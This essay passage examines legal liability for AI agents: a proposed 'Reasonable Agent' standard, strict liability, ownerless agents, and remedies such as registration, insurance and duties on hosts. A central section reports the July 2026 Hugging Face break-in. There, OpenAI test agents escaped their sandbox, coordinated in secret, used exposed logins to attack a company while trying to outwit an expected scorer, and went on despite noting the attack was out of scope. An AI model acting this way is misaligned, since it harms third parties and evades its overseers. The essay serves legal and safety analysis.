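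A developer cannot easily claim to be surprised when users switch approvals off, because Anthropic has found in its own data that experienced users often do. The manager accepted any risk on the shop's behalf. The supplier agreed to none of it, so her choice may affect how the defendants share the damages but should not reduce the total.

Making records so important creates two bad incentives. A developer that is liable when its agent fails to ask has a reason to make the agent ask about everything, which shifts the blame to users who have stopped reading. Courts should therefore not treat every click on "approve" as a considered decision. Companies also have a reason to keep poor logs, because a good log may show that somebody ignored a warning. Yao proposes counting missing or selective logs against the party that controlled them and, if necessary, making that party prove it was not at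 fault.

### A reasonable agent, or liability without fault

Yao's wider proposal is a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would tell courts what care to expect from developers. Despite the name, it judges the design of the system and does not ask whether the software behaved like a reasonable person. It has four requirements:

- Before a high-risk act, the agent describes it and gets confirmation. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
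- When someone may rely on the agent's advice, it discloses its sources and its uncertainty.
- During long tasks, the system periodically checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, including prompts, actions, permissions and approvals.

The shop's agent fails the confirmation requirement, because the login affected a third party and nobody approved it. The log would help a court decide which rules apply by showing that the manager set a goal, that a chain of steps led from it to the login, and that the login was outside the agent's permissions. Yao would treat this as an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and would hold a developer or deployer liable if it failed to require confirmation. If the agent had instead used the supplier's server to mine cryptocurrency, no such chain would connect the act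 to the repair, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

Weil shows that the same distinction could have the opposite effect if courts treated agents as employees. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Likewise, a company would pay for its agent's misconduct on the job, but not when the agent pursued aims of its own. The second case is surely more frightening, and Yao's rule handles it better.

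The standard's main advantage is that a judge can check whether a confirmation step existed without understanding a neural network. But an agent might have a confirmation step and not use it because it classified the login as routine. If having the step is enough, developers can satisfy the standard with a feature that often fails, but if every missed confirmation is a breach, the standard is close to strict liability. Yao asks for proportionate safeguards at foreseeable points of high risk, which leaves courts to decide how often a safeguard may fail. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

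Weil wants stricter rules for companies that develop the most advanced models, like those for people who keep wild animals. If a tiger escapes and hurts someone, its keeper pays, however good the cage was. Under such rules, the supplier would have to prove that the agent caused the damage, but not that a better design existed. That could decide a $50,000 claim, since expert evidence about a model's design might cost more than the claim is worth.

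The two approaches can lead a developer to take the same precautions. Suppose a lawyer's opinion on each found password would cost $600 and prevent $500 of expected harm. A developer that is liable only for carelessness can skip the opinion, and the supplier bears the loss. A strictly liable developer also skips it, because paying $500 on average is cheaper, but it must compensate the supplier. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. A developer that meets Yao's standard can sell a million agents without paying for the harm they still cause. If it had to pay, it would raise the price or sell fewer of them for risky work.

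Existing law would have to be extended to cover the shop. American courts mostly reserve strict liability of this kind for uncommon activities, such as blasting, that threaten serious physical harm even when everyone is careful. Repairing web pages with an agent is neither uncommon nor physically dangerous. Testing a model's ability to hack with its safeguards reduced, as OpenAI was doing in July, fits much better, though the harm there was not physical either. It seems sensible to make developers strictly liable for such tests and to use something like Yao's standard for ordinary commercial agents, with the burden of proof on the developer when the log is missing. The developer should also be able to recover part of the damages from a user who ignored a clear warning, which would give users more reason to read warnings.

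The supplier gets nothing under either approach if the liable company has no money. The congressional panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurance may be enough for losses the size of the supplier's. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability cover to small businesses, and suggests that they charge less for agents with confirmation steps and good logs. The web-services firm would then have a financial reason to install such an agent before anything went wrong.

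## Agents with no owner or chain of command

Liability rules and insurance work only if someone can be identified and made to pay. Suppose the supplier learns from its log that an agent used the old password and overwrote the order records, but can trace the agent only to the address of a rented server, whose customer paid in cryptocurrency under a false name. The supplier has the same claim as before but cannot identify anyone to bring it against.

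An agent that appears to have no owner may have an attentive one who answers its questions within minutes but whom outsiders can't find. Other agents have a known owner who has died or lost interest, have two owners who disagree, or take their tasks from other agents. Each situation causes different problems.

| Situation | Whom the agent can ask | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
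| Nobody can identify the owner | The hidden owner | The hidden owner or the hosting company | Nobody, until someone traces the owner |
| The owner is known but no longer directs the agent | Nobody | The hosting company, or whoever takes over the account | The owner or the owner's estate, if a court finds a basis for it |
| Several principals give conflicting orders | Several people, who give different answers | Any of them, but another may restart it | Usually the principals together |
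| Agents pass tasks among themselves | Other agents | Whoever runs the machines, if they notice | The company that runs them, though no person gave the order |

### Absent owners and owners who disagree

An agent may be left without direction if its owner dies, goes bankrupt or forgets about it. Under the *Restatement*, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. A human agent would learn of the death and stop, but a software agent on a prepaid server may never receive notice and could keep placing orders for the dead owner until the credit runs out. One precaution is to make authority expire unless the owner renews it, for example every 30 days. An agent whose owner has gone would then reach its fallback state within 30 days, though it could do a lot of damage before then.

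It is less clear who should pay for that damage. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), citing Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, warns that owners may escape liability by arguing that they did not directly control or foresee the agent's decisions. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) says a court could hold the maker of an ownerless system strictly liable, even if nobody could have foreseen or prevented the system's separation from its maker. Strict liability seems right for a company that abandons a running agent, since it could have switched the agent off, but it is harsher on a company whose agent a thief has copied.

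Owners who disagree cause a different problem. Suppose two partners own the shop, and the supplier offers to switch the feed back on. One partner tells the agent to accept. The other, who is disputing a bill with the supplier, tells it to leave the feed off. Asking them again only produces the same two answers. OpenAI's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level would favour whichever partner typed last, though it makes sense for one user who changes his mind. Anthropic's rule, to follow the more cautious of two conflicting instructions from an operator, works better here. The agent leaves the feed off and tells both partners why.

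Two conflicting orders can both be cautious. One partner might order the agent to delete customer records because a privacy law requires it, while the other orders it to keep them for a lawsuit. A deletion cannot be undone, so the agent should lock the records and send the partners to a lawyer. The agent can resolve other conflicts by checking whose property is at stake. If the shop and the supplier shared an agent and gave it opposite orders about the feed, the supplier's order would prevail because the supplier owns the server.

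### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 undisputedly belonged to OpenAI, which ran them on its own systems and could switch them off. But no human ordered the attack, and none of the agents had the authority to order it.

Detailed accounts appeared on August 26 in OpenAI's technical report and in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

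The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

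An agent stuck on one such task discovered that it could leave messages for others in an internal store of software packages. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the store this way between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package store, found logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and got into the company's production systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories.

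OpenAI describes the motive as cheating, in the sense that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR puts more weight on their wish to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. METR used software to classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60% were classified as mainly wanting to learn about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR considers the two motives hard to tell apart, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The agents attacked a company partly to get around the check they expected, but OpenAI was not checking transcripts in this way, and they could have submitted their answers and passed.

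The message board soon had something like a chain of command. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents could call for a "hold" or a "veto", and some signed their messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. Some of these controls worked. When one agent asked whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. But in another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

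None of this gave the agents any authority over Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to their own targets, and an agent cannot pass on a permission it doesn't have. Agreement among 700 agents therefore gave them no more right to enter than a single agent had. A signature could prove which agent had sent an order, but not that the agent was entitled to give it. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it".

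In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human, and none where an agent tried. One agent noted that there was "No user" to notify. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead and treated it as the authority. A rule to ask when in doubt would have done little good, because these agents were already asking each other. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to improvised channels.

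People at OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and got onto the internet during training | An internal team saw both |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package store | Responders found the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
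| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff shut the store down and fixed the known flaws, but senior responders did not grasp what the message board meant. Testing resumed |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the agents with Hugging Face and began shutting the tests down |

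Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is hard to dispute for June 27, when responders already knew about the message board. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI does not seem to have ended the attack deliberately. Many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

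METR's findings have some large caveats. OpenAI set the period and agreed the questions, and it could redact non-public information. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The number of messages is probably about right, but the figures on motive are less reliable.

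The lawsuits over the incident will determine what OpenAI owes and to whom. The plaintiffs knew whom to sue because OpenAI clearly owned the agents, but its ownership did not stop the agents while nobody at the company was directing them.

### People who do not know the plan

Agents on the message board could read one another's plans, but a person hired by an agent may see only one small job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post tasks for people. One listing from February 2026 asked someone to meet a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. The listing was presumably a joke or an advertisement, but if its real purpose had been to confirm where David was, whoever took the job would not have known.

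Under criminal law, a person who uses someone unwitting to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. If a poisoner tells a nurse that a syringe contains medicine and she kills a patient by injecting it, the nurse is an "innocent agent" and the poisoner is guilty of the killing. When software makes the plan, there may be no guilty person behind it, because courts do not recognise a guilty mind in software. Krook considers a user who asks for something lawful and whose agent turns to crime, an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish, and a user who orders a team of agents to carry out a crime, which they split among many hired people. In the last scenario the user is plainly guilty, but investigators may struggle to trace the job from a hired worker back to the user.

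Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable where the risk is common knowledge, and would punish people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Krook would also hold developers liable for public harm and systemic risks, but finds punishing the agent itself unsatisfying and impractical.

Strict liability seems too harsh for the workers. Someone who accepts $20 to deliver a parcel cannot investigate the client, so liability would be fairer if it depended on warning signs, such as a request to photograph the guards at a bank. The hiring platform can do more because it handles the payment. It could require a named person behind every agent and tell the worker who that is. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, a worker who becomes suspicious can also walk away and call the police.

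### Stateless ships and stray cattle

Older law has dealt with a similar problem in ships that have no nationality. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under the flag of one state, which has a duty to control it. A warship may board a vessel on the high seas to check its nationality if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has none. Other states may also treat a ship as stateless if it switches between two flags for convenience.

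A ship's missing flag is itself a reason to intervene, so nobody has to find the owner first. A hosting company could likewise suspend an agent that cannot show who is responsible for it. But some states will register almost any ship for a fee, and registries for agents could also compete by accepting almost any agent.

A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay claims even if the owner never appears. *Law-Following AI* notes that such proceedings are really about people's rights in relation to the thing. In a similar case involving an AI agent, a court might seize a cryptocurrency wallet or prepaid server time. The agent's software may be worthless at auction if anyone can download it for free.

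The law on stray cattle is a better model for what to do next. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a landowner may detain livestock that strays onto the land, but must notify the police within 48 hours, as well as the owner if known. The landowner must feed the animals and treat them with reasonable care. After 14 days, the landowner may sell them at a market or public auction and keep enough of the proceeds to cover the damage and costs, but owes the owner any surplus. A hosting company could do much the same with a stray agent by pausing it, preserving its files and logs, publishing a notice, and deleting it if nobody came forward.

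Both comparisons fail because a ship or a cow is in only one place. Seizing it stops it, but an agent may have left a copy elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 post by Anthropic on whether models could replicate themselves without access to a data centre. If they can, pausing one copy will not be enough.

### Remedies and the agents they miss

Most proposals try to ensure that every agent has a person responsible for it, or to limit what agents without one can do. Each depends on somebody to enforce it, and none covers every agent.

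| Remedy | Who enforces it | What an agent outside the scheme can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and identifiers | A registry, and everyone who checks it | Use a person's login, or deal with people who do not check |
| Legal personhood with assets | Courts and creditors | Cause harm with no assets for a court to seize |
| Compulsory insurance | Regulators and insurers | Run uninsured |
| Duties on hosts and payment services | Regulators | Run on private or hijacked machines and pay in cryptocurrency |
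| Refusal by counterparties | Each business for itself | Pose as a human, or break in without asking |
| Duties on the agent | Its developer, through training and testing | Anything, if its developer ignored them |

Under the registration scheme that Blycha and colleagues propose, an agent with no responsible legal person could not register, and one that lost its responsible person would lose its authority. A supplier who found a registered agent in its log could look up whom to contact. The scheme is therefore strong against careless owners but weak against agents that hide. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents used real people's logins and relayed their traffic through another company's systems, so they would have looked like ordinary users if checked when they requested access.

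Registration also does little good if the registered person has no money. Hadfield and Koh discuss legal personhood, under which a victim could sue the agent itself and collect from assets it held. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a version called the "A-corp", a corporation that acts through AI systems. Whatever an agent did under the A-corp's identity would be the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not claim that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. This would help a great deal when agents pass tasks to one another, since a victim would not have to prove which agent did the damage.

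Under the paper's proposal, however, the A-corp's human owners would normally have limited liability. If an A-corp with $10,000 caused the supplier's $50,000 loss, the supplier would recover $10,000 at most, and the owners would keep everything they had already taken out. Lawmakers could require a minimum balance, but then they would have to decide how much harm an agent might do. An abandoned agent also cannot solve the problem by founding its own company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* explains that existing law requires legal persons to oversee a corporation, although an agent might in theory form some other types of business without them.

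Compulsory insurance can pay for larger losses than most agents could cover. It can also help victims of agents that nobody identifies, if lawmakers copy the schemes some countries have for cars. British motor insurers, for example, must fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. If a million agents were insured and unidentified ones caused $20 million of damage a year, a similar fund would add $20 to each annual premium. However, careful owners would pay for damage caused by the agents of hidden owners, who would have no more reason to be careful than before.

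Unlike a fund, hosting companies and payment services can stop an agent. Every agent needs a computer to run on, and most need money. Lawmakers could require these companies to verify their customers, as banks already do, and to suspend an agent when nobody responsible for it answers. *Law-Following AI* similarly suggests technical measures to keep lawless agents off large-scale computing systems. The July attack offers some evidence that agents can be cut off without their owner's cooperation. METR reports that when Hugging Face shut the agents out, it also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them locked out of a customer's hijacked workspace there. OpenAI, the agents' owner, did not yet know about the break-in.

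Suspending an agent can also cause harm, for example if it controls a building's heating. A host should therefore have to give notice if there is time, and switch the agent to its own fallback state if it has a safe one.

Businesses can protect themselves without waiting for a law by refusing to deal with agents that have no identified owner. Blycha and colleagues recommend that organisations admit only registered agents. *How to Count AIs* suggests there will be pressure to make such checks, because people will learn that they can trust their agents only so far and will not want to give them unlimited access to bank accounts and other property. A seller would then want proof that the buyer behind an agent had authorised a purchase. But refusal works only against agents that ask to trade, and some people, such as a whistleblower who uses an agent to contact newspapers, have good reasons to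 stay anonymous.

I would first put duties on hosts and payment services, because they can stop an agent before anyone knows who owns it, and add a compensation fund for harm they fail to prevent. Registration makes both easier, since a host can check a register faster than it can investigate an unknown agent. Legal personhood seems less urgent because it mostly helps with agents that already have owners willing to set up a company and put money in it.

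When an agent has no owner or chain of command, only duties on the agent itself still apply, such as the duty to obey the law. These duties work only if the developer has trained the agent well enough to follow them unsupervised. Many of OpenAI's agents continued the attack after noting that it was out of scope.

### No authority to ask, no authority to act

A simple default would be that an agent is not authorized to act when it has nobody in authority to consult. An agent with an impossible ExploitGym task and no user to consult would report that it could not finish, then stop. An agent whose owner had died would stop placing orders.

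Taken literally, the rule is too strict. It would forbid an agent from writing to its dead owner's family or asking its host to suspend it, which nobody should want. The agent may also have half-finished work that would do harm if abandoned. The default should therefore forbid new commitments, new access and any extension of the agent's own running time, but let the agent wind down safely and call for help.

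Emergencies are harder. Suppose the company that managed a block of flats has gone out of business, but its agent still controls the water valves. A pipe bursts and floods the flat below, and nobody answers the agent's messages. Closing the valve takes a second and anyone can reopen it, while doing nothing could bring down a ceiling, so a default that kept the valve open would be absurd.

The law sometimes lets an agent protect a principal's interests without instructions. In 1874 an English court made a horse's owner pay for its stabling after the horse arrived by train, nobody came to collect it, and the railway company put it in a stable. An older edition of the *Restatement* also let agents who could not reach the principal do what they reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in their charge. These rules assume that a principal exists and would have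 agreed. An ownerless agent has no principal, though any owner would probably want the valve closed.

The exception needs firm limits, because an agent that judges emergencies for itself can justify almost anything. With nobody to ask, the shop's agent was better off acting only if the risk was below B / (L + B), or about 2%. If the loss L stays at $10,000 but an agent puts the benefit B at $1 million instead of $200, the limit rises to

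1,000,000 / 1,010,000 ≈ 99%

The agent would then act even if it was almost certain that it had no right to. An agent that exaggerates the danger, or believes someone who does, would in effect have no limit on its actions.

Developers should therefore define the exception by conditions that are easier to check than the size of the danger. The harm must be serious and imminent, and the agent must have tried to reach a human, including the emergency services. The act must affect only things already in the agent's charge, and somebody must be able to reverse it. Closing the valve meets these conditions unless the valve also supplies the fire sprinklers.

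The supplier's server fails this test. Suppose an ownerless agent sees the supplier's order records disappearing, and the old password would let it disconnect the server. The agent is not responsible for the server, and what looks like an attack may be a technician clearing out old data. The agent should warn the supplier through every ordinary channel and stay out of the server. Sometimes this will be the wrong choice, and the supplier will lose records the agent could have saved. But an exception that let the agent intervene in those cases would also let it intervene when it had merely persuaded itself there was an attack.

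A justified emergency act can still create a duty to pay for the damage. In 1910 a Minnesota court considered a ship that had stayed tied to someone else's dock during a storm and damaged it. The crew had been right to stay, but the shipowner still had to pay $500. If the agent closes the right valve and the sudden pressure breaks a neighbour's boiler, the neighbour has done nothing wrong either, but the agent has no owner who can be made to pay. To avoid protecting one flat at a neighbour's expense, a compensation fund should cover that loss too.
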